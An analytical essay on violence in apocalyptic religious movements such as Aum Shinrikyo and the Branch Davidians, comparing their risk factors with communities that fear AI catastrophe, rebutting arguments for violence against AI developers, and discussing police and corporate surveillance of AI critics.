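Two US Air Force officers made a broader comparison in their master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, *Triggers of Violence in New Religious Movements* (Taylor and Struve, 2012). They studied 52 groups from the period after the Second World War, eight of them violent, drawn from databases at the University of Virginia and Virginia Commonwealth University. They scored each group from 0 to 5 on ten attributes chosen from earlier research, using Aum Shinrikyo, the Branch Davidians, Peoples Temple and Scientology as yardsticks.

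| Attribute | Average, violent groups | Average, nonviolent groups |
|---|---|---|
| Dramatic denouement | 4.00 | 0.11 |
| Strict rules and high commitment | 3.88 | 0.93 |
| Apocalyptic teachings | 3.75 | 0.82 |
| Isolation | 3.63 | 0.75 |
| Supernaturalism | 4.13 | 1.75 |
| Group fragility | 2.88 | 0.52 |
| Charismatic leader | 4.25 | 2.05 |
| Leader's absolute authority | 3.13 | 1.18 |
| Repression by the state | 1.75 | 0.93 |
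| New religion or teachings | 3.00 | 2.27 |

The differences were statistically significant for every attribute except the last two. Taylor and Struve judged that the first four in the table best separated violent from nonviolent groups. But the first, dramatic denouement, is close to a measure of violence itself, because they define it as the point at which outside pressure or internal paranoia reaches a climax and the group acts out violently. A group that has killed people will naturally score high on it, so this attribute is almost useless for predicting violence, even though it shows the largest gap in the table.

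The other scores have problems too. Taylor and Struve call the subjectivity of their scoring the study's biggest limitation, and three of the four groups they used as benchmarks for scoring were notorious for violence. They counted Synanon, a drug rehabilitation programme that became a religion, as nonviolent, although its founder pleaded no contest in 1980 to conspiring to murder a lawyer. Their sample leaves out the Rajneesh movement, whose members poisoned hundreds of people in Oregon in 1984. With only eight violent groups in the study, reclassifying or adding one or two could shift the averages noticeably.

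Taylor and Struve also measured how closely the groups resembled each other. One cluster contained all eight violent groups and seven peaceful ones, and a second version of the analysis gave a similar split. They concluded that a new movement in this cluster would have at least a 50% chance of becoming violent. However, they had tried several similarity cut-offs before settling on ones that separated the groups well.

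The 50% figure also depends on the sample's unusually high share of violent groups, about 15%. Suppose that ten of the 1,200 active cults in the Canadian agency's estimate were violent. If the cluster included all ten and 16% of the peaceful groups, the same share as in the thesis, it would contain about 200 groups, and only 5% of them would be violent.

The scores offer a rough check on Wessinger's hypothesis. Violent groups scored much higher on fragility, which fits her claim about failing goals, but not significantly higher on state repression. That doesn't refute her claim about persecution, which is about whether members feel persecuted, and a group can feel persecuted even when the state has barely noticed it.

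### How well do the types hold up?

Wessinger warns that her categories overlap and that a group can move between them. Aum Shinrikyo planned to overthrow the Japanese government, which sounds revolutionary, but she classes it as fragile because its actual killings were meant to protect its leader's failing prophecies. Jonestown was fragile, had a revolutionary ideology and was, in her words, under assault in "a real sense". The overlap may be a fair description of complicated groups, but it limits what anyone can predict from the types. She also assigned the types partly by who started the violence, which nobody can know before it happens.

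The hypothesis has a similar weakness. Wessinger writes that she drew it from two other scholars' research on Jonestown and Aum Shinrikyo, so those two cases can't independently test it. Heaven's Gate is a more independent case but fits the hypothesis less well. She says the group was not really persecuted when its members died, and she traces Applewhite's sense of persecution back at least 25 years. If old resentment and a mildly unfriendly society are enough, nearly every unusual group would qualify.

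A halt in recruitment, one of her signs of danger, is also not much help in predicting when violence will occur. Heaven's Gate stopped seeking converts in 1976 and didn't start again for 17 years, and there was no mass suicide during that time. Eight of the 38 followers who died with Applewhite had joined in the 1990s.

Chen Tao, a Taiwanese group that had settled in Garland, Texas, is the most useful nonviolent comparison in the book. Its members expected a nuclear war in 1999, believed in reincarnation and thought that devils possessed most people in East Asia. Their leader predicted that God would appear on television on 25 March 1998 and in person six days later. When the broadcast did not happen, he told reporters to treat the second prediction as nonsense. On 31 March he offered to let his followers stone or crucify him, and they declined.

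Chen Tao's prophecy failed, but reporters and police treated the group politely, its members didn't feel persecuted, and nobody got hurt. Wessinger's hypothesis predicts this outcome. But Chen Tao's book condemned suicide as the work of devils, which could explain the peaceful outcome just as well. Telling the two explanations apart would require studying many more peaceful groups whose prophecies failed, including some that felt persecuted and some that didn't.

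### Comparing the factors with people who fear AI catastrophe

These typologies are based mostly on religious groups, but it is not very reassuring in itself that AI doom is a secular belief. Hall (2001), in *Religion and Violence*, urges caution about theories that treat violence as essential to religion, and notes that religion can amplify conflicts that have other main causes. Jones openly derided religion, and Jonestown's residents died for a socialist community. A secular group could just as well have a domineering leader, cut itself off from the world and see its goal failing.

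The organizations and communities that fear AI catastrophe lack most of these factors. They have no leader with the power to rearrange marriages, as Di Mambro did, or to decide who will be saved. They have no remote settlement and no rule against hearing critics, and they argue with their opponents in public. Some people find their jobs, housing and friends among others who share the fear, so they could lose a great deal by changing their minds. Wessinger also worries about groups that are hard to leave, but mainly when they have other dangerous traits.

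These communities also still try to persuade governments, companies and voters, because they can't stop AI development by themselves. Wessinger considers such outreach reassuring as long as the message isn't revolutionary or hateful. It would be a bad sign if a group decided that persuasion was pointless and began to prepare on its own.

The fear of AI doom also involves no belief in another world. Wessinger is particularly concerned about groups that combine an expected catastrophe with reincarnation and a sense of persecution, because members may come to see life on Earth as disposable. The Solar Temple could shift its hope of salvation from Earth to Sirius, but someone who fears that AI will kill everyone has no other world to hope for, and dying early would save nobody. The violence against a group's own members that accounts for nearly all the deaths in the three fragile groups therefore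 has no obvious counterpart among people who fear AI doom.

Two factors are clearly present among people who fear AI catastrophe. Many expect it soon, and they have reason to think their goal is failing, since companies keep building more capable systems. Wessinger's dangerous combination also includes a sense of persecution, which appears to be weak here. The heads of the major AI companies signed the 2023 statement on extinction, which makes it hard to portray the fear as a forbidden truth. Police surveillance like that reported by Sledge and Biddle could strengthen the sense of persecution if officers extended it to people who fear extinction.

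Stop AI's dispute with one of its founders over money and nonviolence is the closest match to the Canadian warning signs, and it resembles both a struggle for control and a hardening of rhetoric. But Stop AI made its accusations publicly, whereas Aum Shinrikyo hid its crimes. Wessinger notes that groups that practise violence internally are unlikely to let outsiders see it, so public behaviour is only a partial guide.

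All these factors describe groups. One person acting alone, or a few who leave a larger community, could also believe that the end is near and that every effort to stop it is failing, and they would have no commune or guru for others to notice. They would have little reason to die with fellow believers, but might see a reason to attack the people building AI. Jonestown, the Solar Temple and Heaven's Gate are poor guides to such attacks, because their members were not trying to stop the catastrophe they expected.

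## Do people who want to prevent the end behave differently from those who want to bring it on?

People who expect a catastrophe can wait for it, try to hasten it, or try to avert it. Those who wait have little to gain by attacking outsiders, while those who want to hasten the end may want a great many people to die. Those who want to avert it are trying to save lives, but may see a reason to attack the people they blame for the danger.

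### Waiting, hastening and averting

Many American evangelicals hold a doctrine called dispensationalism, which teaches that God has already fixed how and when this world will be destroyed, so believers can only wait and keep their faith. Wojcik (2011) notes in *Avertive Apocalypticism* that dispensationalists often consider it heresy to try to prevent the destruction, even by promoting peace in the Middle East.

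The philosopher Émile Torres writes in *Apocalypse Soon?* that Christian Identity, a white supremacist movement in the United States, believes God commands it to bring about the apocalypse through catastrophic violence.

Wojcik studies people who try to avert the apocalypse. For more than twenty years Veronica Lueken, a Catholic visionary in New York, relayed messages from the Virgin Mary about a comet and a world war that would together kill three-quarters of humanity. People could prevent this by doing penance, praying the rosary and returning to traditional Catholicism. The Aetherius Society, a religion based on messages from space, stores its members' prayers in "Spiritual Energy Batteries" and releases them to stop wars and earthquakes. When physicists switched on the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, some people feared that it would destroy the Earth and asked online for prayers and ceremonies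 to protect the planet. Wojcik also includes secular efforts, such as Jonathan Schell's *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), which warned that nuclear war would end civilization and argued for disarmament.

A claim to have averted a disaster is hard to disprove. In the 1980s, members of the Church Universal and Triumphant moved to Montana and built fallout shelters. Their leader, Elizabeth Clare Prophet, named dates in March and April 1990 when a nuclear war might begin. After the dates passed, she told members that their prayers and preparations had prevented the war. At least half of the three to four thousand people who had moved there left the area, some disillusioned.

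People who fear AI catastrophe could end up in a similar position. If advanced AI arrives and nobody dies, they could say their warnings worked, and they might be right. The way to tell a good warning from a bad one is to ask beforehand what evidence would show the danger is smaller than they think.

### From yoga group to nerve gas

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese group that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, shows that a group can go from trying to prevent the end to trying to cause it. Wojcik lists Aum among the groups that believed the end was inevitable, but Wessinger's history of Aum begins with a plan to prevent it.

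Aum's founder, Chizuo Matsumoto, was a partially sighted acupuncturist from a poor family. He lost his herbalist's licence in 1982 for selling bogus medicines. Two years later he and fifteen followers left Agonshu, a new religion, and started a yoga and meditation group. He claimed he could levitate, and that a god had appointed him to lead an army of gods and create Shambhala, a Buddhist kingdom of people with psychic powers. In 1987 he changed his name to Shoko Asahara and renamed the group Aum Shinrikyo, which means roughly "Aum, the teaching of supreme truth".

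That May, Asahara predicted a nuclear war between 1999 and 2003. He guaranteed that Aum could prevent it by setting up a centre led by an enlightened person in every country. He also said that 30,000 people would have to become renunciants, who gave Aum their property, cut off their families and lived in its communes. By 1995 only about 1,200 people in Japan had done so.

Aum taught that painful ordeals led to salvation, and it forced them on members who resisted. In 1988 a young member died while others held him in very cold water. Aum was applying for legal recognition as a religion, so its leaders hid the death. In February 1989 they murdered a member who knew about the death and wanted to leave. Asahara justified such killings by distorting a Tibetan Buddhist term, *poa*. He taught that a murder ordered by the guru helped the victim by stopping them from accumulating bad karma and sending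 them to a better rebirth.

Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer for members' families, discovered that Kyoto University had never tested Asahara's blood, which Aum sold to followers to drink. Aum had falsely claimed that the university found unique DNA in it. In November 1989, before Sakamoto could publish this, Aum members murdered him, his wife and their 14-month-old son. Police found the bodies only after one of the killers confessed in 1995.

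In 1990 Asahara and 24 other members of Aum ran for parliament. Their supporters campaigned in masks of Asahara's face and sang his name over and over. All 25 lost badly, with Asahara receiving 1,783 votes, and the press mocked them. He then gathered about a thousand followers on a remote island and announced that Aum would no longer try to save everyone, only its own members, who would inherit the Earth after Armageddon. According to Wessinger, by 1990 Asahara had also ordered his scientists to develop weapons of mass destruction.

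The election defeat is sometimes presented as the moment Aum turned violent, but by then its members had already committed four murders. The defeat seems to have changed whom Asahara hoped to save, and he became steadily more pessimistic:

| When he spoke | When the war would come | Who could escape |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 1999 to 2003 | Everyone, if Aum spread around the world |
| 1992 | 1999 | About a tenth of humanity, with Aum's members building the new world |
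| 1993 | 1997, "without fail" | Aum's members |
| March 1995 | 1995 | Aum's members |

According to Wessinger, Asahara changed the dates because a nearer date attracted recruits and made members more committed. But he also claimed to be infallible, so each prediction increased the pressure to make the war happen.

Aum grew more secretive as it had more to hide. It bought land without revealing who the buyer was, and turned away police and firefighters after gas leaked from its buildings. Leaders told members who fell ill that American aircraft had gassed them, and told anyone who asked about the "secret work" to get back to their jobs. They also kidnapped, drugged and imprisoned people who tried to leave. Police later attributed 31 deaths between October 1988 and March 1995 to the group, at least eight of them caused by its ordeals.

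In June 1994 Aum members released sarin, a nerve gas, in the city of Matsumoto, where three judges were about to rule on a land dispute involving the group. The gas killed seven people and injured about 600, including all three judges. Police suspected a local man whose wife was in a coma from the gas.

On 20 March 1995, five members, including a heart surgeon and a former graduate student in particle physics, released sarin on five Tokyo subway trains heading for Kasumigaseki, the station near the headquarters of the National Police Agency. The attack killed 12 people according to Wessinger, or 13 according to Taylor and Struve, and injured more than 5,000.

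### Did Aum want to start the final war?

The Canadian Security Intelligence Service described the subway attack as an attempt to cause mass casualties "in the hope of precipitating a world war" and so fulfil Aum's prophecy. Wessinger thinks the attack's immediate purpose was to stop a police raid.

The timing supports Wessinger. Journalists had been expecting a raid since the start of 1995. On about 17 March police leaked the plan to the press, and two days later they raided Aum's centre in Osaka. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline* reports that Asahara learned of the likely raid on 18 March and ordered the attack, "probably to cause chaos and avert a raid". The choice of station also fits that motive. If the aim was delay, the attack achieved almost nothing, since about 3,500 police and soldiers raided Aum's 25 centres in Japan on 22 March.

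Five days before the subway attack, however, Aum members had tried to release a biological agent at the same station, but their equipment failed. They may already have been trying to disrupt the police, since rumours of a raid had begun more than two months earlier. But the earlier attempt means that Asahara had thought of attacking the station before 18 March.

Ian Reader, a scholar of Japanese religion, also rejects the Canadian explanation. In *Spectres and shadows* (2002), he criticizes intelligence agencies for claiming that Aum was trying to start a final war. In *Globally Aum* (2012), he calls Aum's failure to attract enough followers a significant factor in its turn to violence, and adds that Aum regarded everyone outside the group as an enemy who deserved punishment. Punishment is a different motive from starting a war or delaying a raid, and it helps explain why members were willing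 to gas commuters who had nothing to do with the police.

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who interviewed former Aum members for *Destroying the World to Save It* (1999), put more weight on the wish to bring on the end. He thought Aum had gone from expecting Armageddon to trying to cause it. Some of Aum's actions are hard to explain otherwise. Its members looked for the Ebola virus in Zaire in 1992 and sprayed Tokyo with what they believed was anthrax in 1993, although the police were paying them little attention at the time. A senior member's notebook also contained plans for a coup in November 1995.

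The most detailed research on Aum's weapons is CNAS's *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), from a project led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary. According to NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, the researchers interviewed key members of the group, including some on death row. The study focuses on how Aum developed its weapons, so it is a better guide to the group's abilities than to its motives. Members' accounts of motive are also hard to trust, because they had reasons to shift the blame. At their trials, Aum's other leaders said that Asahara had given the orders, while Asahara said that he was blind and that his deputies had not told him what they were doing.

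The two explanations are easier to reconcile if they apply to different decisions. Aum began developing weapons about five years before the raid, so the raid cannot explain why it wanted them. The wish to fulfill a prophecy explains that better. But the raid best explains why Aum used sarin on that particular Monday. Wessinger's full account includes both motives, while the Canadian service mistakenly applied the long-term motive to the attack itself.

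Nearly all of Aum's deadliest acts were attempts to protect the group. Its members killed to stop a defector from talking, a lawyer from publishing, judges from ruling and police from searching. The biological attacks, which look most like attempts to bring on Armageddon, are not known to have killed anyone, but that is because the weapons didn't work. A competent group with the same aims could have killed far more people.

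### Torres on apocalyptic terrorism

In *Apocalypse Soon?* (*Skeptic* magazine, 2016), Torres predicts that apocalyptic terrorism may become one of the greatest threats to civilization by the end of this century, and could even cause human extinction. Torres argues that secular terrorists usually treat violence as a means to a political end, whereas religious terrorists tend to treat it as an end in itself, and that new technologies will let small groups do much more damage. The dangerous believers are those the historian Richard Landes calls "active cataclysmic", who see themselves as participants in the final events. Torres puts Aum, the Islamic State, Christian Identity and the "Armageddon lobby" in this category. The "Armageddon lobby" refers to American dispensationalists who hope for the end and have some influence on politics.

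The category of people who want to bring on the end is too broad to predict violence. It includes lobbyists who welcome the end, whose lobbying is legal, and people who release nerve gas, and the two groups have little in common. Reader also warned in 2002 against drawing parallels between Aum and Christian Identity. Torres says that most people who expect the end pose no immediate danger, but identifies the few who do only by their belief that they have a part to play in it.

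Forecasts like this one also have a mixed record. Reader writes that US officials concluded after the subway attack that future terrorism would be religious, indiscriminate and chemical or biological. Between 1998 and 2001 the government spent billions of dollars preparing for it. The terrorism scholar David Rapoport was one of a few who objected, arguing in 1999 that conventional weapons were still the main danger. Two years later al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people with hijacked aircraft. The officials were wrong about the weapons, though Reader grants that they were right to expect religious terrorists who wanted mass casualties.

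Torres has since become a leading critic of the ideas behind much AI research. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the term TESCREAL for a group of overlapping beliefs. These include transhumanism (the hope of using technology to surpass human limits) and longtermism (the view that protecting the far future is a key moral priority). Torres argues that people who imagine trillions of future lives in a technological paradise could excuse terrible acts to secure it. Critics such as the sociologist James Hughes reply that the term lumps together people who disagree with one another and makes loose connections look like a conspiracy.

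Torres's argument applies best to people who hope AI will create such a paradise if it goes well, the group closest to Wojcik's avertive millennialists. But someone who believes none of this can still fear extinction from AI because they don't want their children to die.

### How peaceful are averting movements?

Wojcik's examples do not establish that people who try to prevent the end are safer than people who try to cause it. Nearly all the examples are peaceful, but he chose them to show the variety of avertive beliefs and did not count how many such movements turned violent. He calls for more research on when these beliefs lead to violence and when they lead to social reform. Nobody appears to have compared the rates of violence in averting, waiting and hastening groups of similar size, which would answer the question.

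Most of his examples also involve a remedy that doesn't require stopping any particular person. Lueken's followers blamed the coming disaster on sin, so they could fight it by praying. Even the people who prayed about the Large Hadron Collider, who feared a specific machine run by identifiable scientists, believed that their prayers could protect the Earth from a distance. People who fear AI catastrophe mostly have no such remedy, because they think companies and governments have to change what they are doing.

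Trying to avert a catastrophe becomes dangerous when believers think that certain people are causing it and must be destroyed. Wojcik suggests that ideas of this kind may have influenced Nazism. Wessinger goes further and classes the Holocaust as avertive, because the Nazis believed that Jews would destroy the Germans unless the Germans killed them first. The threat was an antisemitic invention, but it let the killers present genocide as self-defence. They also expected a perfect German Reich to follow, so they were trying to bring on a new era as well as claiming to prevent a catastrophe.

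The Holocaust shows that people who want to prevent a catastrophe can commit mass murder. But it is a poor guide to how often movements with that aim turn violent, because a state carried it out and hatred of Jews was much older than the Nazis' fear of a coming catastrophe.

### People who fear AI catastrophe as averters

People who fear AI catastrophe are trying to avert it, which rules out some of the reasoning that made Aum dangerous. Aum could give up on preventing Armageddon and start working towards it because its members expected to survive and build a new world. People who believe that AI will kill everyone, themselves included, would gain nothing by helping it do so, even if they came to think their campaign had failed. They might despair or stop caring instead. They also have no equivalent of *poa*, which let Aum's members believe that murder was good for the victim.

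People who want to prevent the end have no use for mass death, with one exception. Someone who thinks the alternative is extinction may accept a smaller catastrophe to prevent it. In a 2023 essay for *Time*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that nuclear-armed countries should accept some risk of nuclear war if necessary to prevent large AI training runs. He was describing how governments might enforce an international agreement, and he has rejected violence by individuals. But people who are less careful about who should act could make the same comparison between a terrible war and the death of everyone.

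The more likely danger is an attack on a few people. Most people accept that violence can be justified to defend someone else from a killer, usually on the condition that the threat is imminent, nothing less would stop it and the force is proportionate to the harm. Someone convinced that particular executives or researchers are about to cause extinction may think an attack on them meets all three conditions. The requirement of proportion then places almost no limit on what they do, because any number of victims is small compared with everyone alive.

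This reasoning fails because nobody can tell whether killing someone has made extinction less likely. About eight billion people are alive today, so a murder that reduced the chance of extinction by one in a billion would save eight lives on average, which seems to justify it. But nobody can measure such a small change. Several companies are building advanced AI, and each could replace anyone it lost. An attack could also discredit peaceful campaigners, make companies more secretive and turn politicians against regulation. If it raised the chance of extinction by one in a billion, eight people would die on average, in addition to the victim.

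The other two conditions fail as well. Even people who are very worried about AI disagree by years about when the danger will arrive, so it is hard to call the threat imminent in the way a raised gun is. No one can show that only violence would work while governments are still debating what to do. The argument from defence of others therefore requires much more certainty than someone who puts the chance of extinction at ten or even fifty per cent can honestly claim.

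No attack on people in the AI industry has yet been proven to have this motive. The man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home has pleaded not guilty, and no court has decided what he did or why.

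## Can the response of authorities provoke the violence they fear?

Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in Tokyo days before a police raid, and the killings at Jonestown began during an unwelcome visit by a congressman. Many scholars therefore think millenarian violence develops through the interaction between a group and its opponents. Each side can take the other's actions as proof that its fears were right, as when a group that expects persecution is raided, or when police who expect violence see the group preparing to defend itself.

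### The spiral of amplification

The Canadian Security Intelligence Service calls this process a "spiral of amplification". It works in five steps:

1. The authorities impose a sanction, such as a search or an arrest.
2. Members take the sanction as an attack on the group's existence, which strengthens their apocalyptic beliefs.
3. They withdraw further from society, prepare to fight and break more laws.
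4. The authorities respond to this behaviour with heavier sanctions.
5. Each round makes the next one harsher, until members believe that violence will bring about the end they have been expecting.

This sequence can unfold without anyone wanting a fight. Authorities can't tell from outside whether a group bought its rifles for defence or for an attack, and the group can mistake a lawful search for the start of a massacre.

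The Canadian analysts add that groups often turn violent only after contact with the state. That is weak evidence that the state caused the violence, because police usually take an interest in groups that are already breaking the law. Taylor and Struve's scores don't support a strong version of the idea either, since the violent groups they scored had not faced significantly more state repression than the peaceful ones.

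Some evidence comes from outside religious sects. *Explaining Homegrown Western Jihadists* (McCauley, 2018) quotes a former head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, who said the invasion of Iraq convinced more people of Osama bin Laden's claim that Islam was under attack. The political scientist John Mueller reviewed 117 Islamist plots and attacks against the United States and concluded that anger at American foreign policy drove almost all of them. However, a war is a far greater provocation than the police keeping a file on someone.

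Polls of US Muslims come closer to measuring the everyday experience of suspicion. Respondents who perceived more discrimination were more likely to see the war on terrorism as a war on Islam. Between January and June 2016, the share who said people had called them offensive names since the terrorist attacks of late 2015 fell from 73% to 19%. The share who saw a war on Islam also fell, but approval of violence against civilians barely changed. The polls therefore support the early steps of the spiral better than the last step, to violence. Even the support for the early steps is weak. Anyone insulted before January should still have said yes in June, so different respondents or different ways of answering must explain part of the fall.

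### Fifty-one days at Waco

The Branch Davidians were a religious community with roots in Seventh-day Adventism. They lived at Mount Carmel, near Waco, Texas, and believed that their leader, David Koresh, could interpret the Seven Seals in the Book of Revelation. They expected "Babylon", their name for the sinful world outside, to kill Koresh in the final battle, after which he would return to establish God's kingdom.

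The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF) suspected the Davidians of making illegal machine guns. On 28 February 1993, dozens of armed agents arrived to search the property and arrest Koresh. The Davidians knew they were coming. Four agents and five Davidians died in the gunfight, and agents shot dead a sixth Davidian that afternoon as he tried to walk back to Mount Carmel. Each side said the other had fired first. Either way, the raid fit Koresh's prediction that armed agents of Babylon would attack the community.

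The FBI then surrounded the property. On 2 March, Koresh promised to surrender if radio stations broadcast a sermon he had recorded. They did, but he said God had told him to wait. Over the following weeks 35 people left, 21 of them children. The FBI's negotiators talked to the people inside while its tactical commanders cut off the electricity, shone bright lights at the building and played loud noise through the night. According to Wessinger, the FBI increased this pressure each time people came out, so those who remained saw cooperation punished.

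Two Bible scholars, James Tabor and Phillip Arnold, tried another approach after the FBI ignored their offers of help. The Davidians believed they were living in the Fifth Seal, a passage in Revelation in which some of the faithful are killed and the rest must wait a short time before they die too. Without disputing that Revelation applied to Mount Carmel, Tabor and Arnold argued in a radio broadcast that the wait would last much longer than a few months, and that other passages required Koresh to spread his message to the world, which he could do from prison. Koresh's deputy had already told negotiators that the Davidians would come out if Arnold could prove from the Bible that they should, whether or not Koresh agreed.

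On 14 April Koresh wrote that God had allowed him to set down his interpretation of the Seven Seals, and that he would surrender once Tabor and Arnold had the manuscript. Negotiators recorded the Davidians cheering at the news. Two days later he said he had finished the First Seal. At that pace, the other six would have taken until about 28 April.

The FBI didn't wait, and on the morning of 19 April it used tanks to break holes in the building and pump in tear gas. About six hours later, fires broke out and quickly destroyed the building. Wessinger counts 74 dead, including 23 children, while other published counts go as high as 76. Nine people escaped, one of them carrying a disk with the text on the First Seal.

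### Who was to blame?

Official reviews reached different conclusions partly because they examined different things. The Treasury Department, which ran the ATF, found in 1993 that the raid's commanders went ahead even though they knew they had lost the element of surprise, and that they later misled the public about it. The Justice Department's main evaluation that year largely cleared the FBI. But Alan Stone, a Harvard psychiatrist the department had asked for an independent opinion, thought the FBI had wrongly assumed that more pressure would make the Davidians give in.

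A 1996 House of Representatives report held Koresh ultimately responsible for the deaths. It also found that the ATF could have arrested him away from Mount Carmel, and that Attorney General Janet Reno was wrong to approve the final assault.

Former senator John Danforth later led an inquiry into whether government agents had killed the Davidians. In 2000 he concluded that the agents had neither started the fire nor shot at anyone on the last day, and that Davidians had set fires in several places and shot some of their own people. He was investigating misconduct rather than bad judgment, so he didn't settle whether the assault had been wise.

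Michael Barkun, a political scientist who studies millenarian movements, wrote soon after the fire that officials' most damaging mistake was not taking the Davidians' religious beliefs seriously. They saw the beliefs as delusions or as a cover for something else, so they did not notice that each show of force made Koresh's prophecies look more accurate.

Wessinger puts most of the blame on the government. She argues that the Davidians were willing to die for their faith but did not want to, and her evidence is that they kept negotiating to the end. She thinks the persecution helped them endure the pressure by making them more confident that God's plan was working. They killed nobody between the raid and the final assault, so rising pressure did not lead steadily to more violence.

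Those who blame Koresh point out that he had stockpiled weapons, that his followers had killed four agents, and that he had already broken one promise to come out. They add that adults who set fire to a building full of children, or shot them, were responsible for that choice. Officials had reason to doubt Koresh's latest promise, which was to surrender once he finished writing. But Wessinger says FBI agents didn't tell Reno about it when she asked whether there was any reason to keep waiting. Even if the promise was probably false, waiting another two weeks to test it would have done little harm compared with the risk of an assault. The FBI can be responsible for taking an unnecessary risk of something like the fire even if the Davidians were responsible for the fire itself.

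### The Montana Freemen

Three years later the FBI faced the Montana Freemen, another armed group that called the federal government Babylon. The group aimed to start a second American revolution and create republics that obeyed God's laws. Many of its members were wanted for financial fraud. On 25 March 1996, agents tricked two of the leaders into leaving their ranch and arrested them without a fight, then surrounded the ranch from a distance.

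This time the FBI asked scholars for advice, including Barkun, Arnold and Wessinger. They urged it to keep the siege low-key and not to make the Freemen lose hope of achieving their goal. They also recommended mediators who understood the Freemen's beliefs but did not share them. Arnold spent four days with the negotiators in Montana, and Wessinger credits this with helping to bring out a couple and two girls aged eight and ten. Reporters also interviewed relatives, who described the Freemen as farmers and ranchers, and this made it harder to see them only as dangerous fanatics.

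The remaining Freemen gave themselves up after 81 days. The FBI's terms let them believe they were moving their fight to the federal courts rather than surrendering. Agents had offered them a way out without abandoning their cause, which is close to what Tabor and Arnold had offered Koresh.

In her account of this success, Wessinger is partly assessing her own advice. She concedes that the FBI also cut off the ranch's electricity and that this may have helped. The two sieges also differed in that nobody had died at the start of the Montana standoff, two leaders were already in jail, and the Freemen had no messiah who had to approve the terms. Two cases are too few to establish how much difference the FBI's patience made, but they do show that an armed group with a theology of violence will sometimes leave peacefully if its members can keep their self-respect.

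### When police wait too long

Japanese police made the opposite mistake with Aum Shinrikyo. When the lawyer Tsutsumi Sakamoto vanished with his wife and baby in November 1989, his colleagues suspected Aum at once, and there was an Aum badge in the family's apartment, but the police treated the case as a disappearance. In late 1994 they found chemical traces of sarin in soil near Aum's main compound, but they did not raid the group nationwide until March 1995.

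The delay was understandable. Post-war Japanese law strongly protected religious organizations because the pre-war state had persecuted them, and separate regional forces were investigating separate crimes. But the delay gave Aum more than five years to kill people and develop weapons. When police finally prepared to act, their plan leaked, giving Aum a reason to strike first.

Some scholars made a similar mistake. Aum paid for two American experts on new religions to fly to Japan in May 1995, where they publicly defended the group's rights against the police. Wessinger wants officials to listen to unconventional groups, but she warns her colleagues against giving any group a "clean bill of health".

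A rule that fits both Waco and Aum is that police should decide whether to act based on evidence of a specific crime, however sincere the suspects' beliefs, and use what they know of those beliefs to choose a method that doesn't fit the group's prophecy. Police should have investigated Aum much more determinedly after the Sakamoto murders in 1989. The suspected machine guns at Mount Carmel also justified an investigation, but an arrest in town would have looked much less like the final battle than an armed raid on the community's home.

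The rule is harder to apply once a siege has begun. Waiting is safe only if nobody inside is in immediate danger and the group cannot use the time to prepare something worse. The FBI cited the welfare of the children as a reason to end the siege at Waco, and Aum used its years of freedom to make nerve gas.

### Measures against AI critics

US police have begun to treat some lawful criticism of AI as a warning sign. The bulletin that Sledge and Biddle obtained came from the Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, a Philadelphia office that shares intelligence among police agencies. In December 2025 its analysts wrote that violent extremists were probably interested in attacking AI data centres. They acknowledged having no specific information about any local plan, but listed calls for boycotts and "extensive criticism of higher utility bills" as indicators of increased threat. They also cited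 a post on an anti-capitalist blog that called for a "Butlerian Jihad Against AI", a reference to the revolt against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. The post urged readers to attack but named no target. Comments on a different post discussed a proposed Amazon data centre as a potential target. A police spokesman said such assessments were not meant to portray protected speech as criminal.

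The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the centre shared the bulletin with other law enforcement agencies. WIRED's *US Law Enforcement Warns of ‘Anti-Tech Extremism’ as AI Hatred Grows* draws on more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports from the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and local intelligence centres. In one of these reports, quoted by Tom's Hardware, a New York bureau predicted that large protests over AI might "devolve into civil unrest and anti-tech violent extremist activity".

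Other evidence of a crackdown is more speculative. *Feds Target AI Critics As "Foreign Agents"* (Klippenstein, 2026) describes a Justice Department warning that people who further a foreign power's goals at demonstrations must notify the government. The warning named no protest, but Klippenstein infers that it was aimed at opponents of AI, since President Trump had begun blaming China for that opposition two days earlier.

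AI advocacy groups also want the government to classify AI as critical infrastructure, like dams and hospitals. *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* (Boguslaw, 2026) reports that this would let companies and federal agencies exchange more information about US citizens, and cites unnamed sources who think it would mainly increase surveillance of critics. Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the groups, says it wants the classification because almost every other critical sector now depends on AI.

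Companies also do their own monitoring. In September 2026 Boguslaw reported that Anthropic tracks protests near its executives and property, watches "persons of interest" and reports some of them to police. A security manager recalled that an hour's warning had let the company steer an executive around a protest, which did the protesters no harm. But the company also advertised for an analyst to investigate threats including terrorism, crime and "activism". Ulaş (2026) reports in *Yapay Zekâ Devinden Tartışma Yaratan Hamle* that Anthropic denies spying on activists.

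Police have also arrested protesters for what they did, as in February 2025, when members of Stop AI blocked the doors of OpenAI's San Francisco office. Arrest is an ordinary response to civil disobedience, and people who block doors usually expect it.

### Could suspicion push AI critics towards violence?

Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thinks authorities could provoke the violence they fear. In *War Against Technology* (2026), he argues that treating peaceful critics as extremists would support the extremists' story that technology serves surveillance and oppression. In *A Silent Escalation* (2026), he says governments and companies should instead talk to critics, including people worried about existential risk. *Beyond Misuse*, a 2026 article from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, likewise predicts that treating opposition to AI as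 a security problem would probably speed up the violence. These forecasts are based on other movements, and Lubrano doesn't identify anyone whom surveillance has driven to attack an AI company.

Others stress that the threats are real. Besides the Altman and Indianapolis attacks, The National (2026) lists a foiled plan to attack a sporting event at the White House. The Justice Department named opposition to data centres as one motive for the plan. Boguslaw cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Anthropic's security staff were already tracking several people involved in incidents that the company reported to police. Anthropic also reported a man who had told its chatbot, Claude, that he had bought a rifle and had the company's chief executive "in his sights". He later said he was joking, but checking on him was reasonable because nobody could have known that beforehand.

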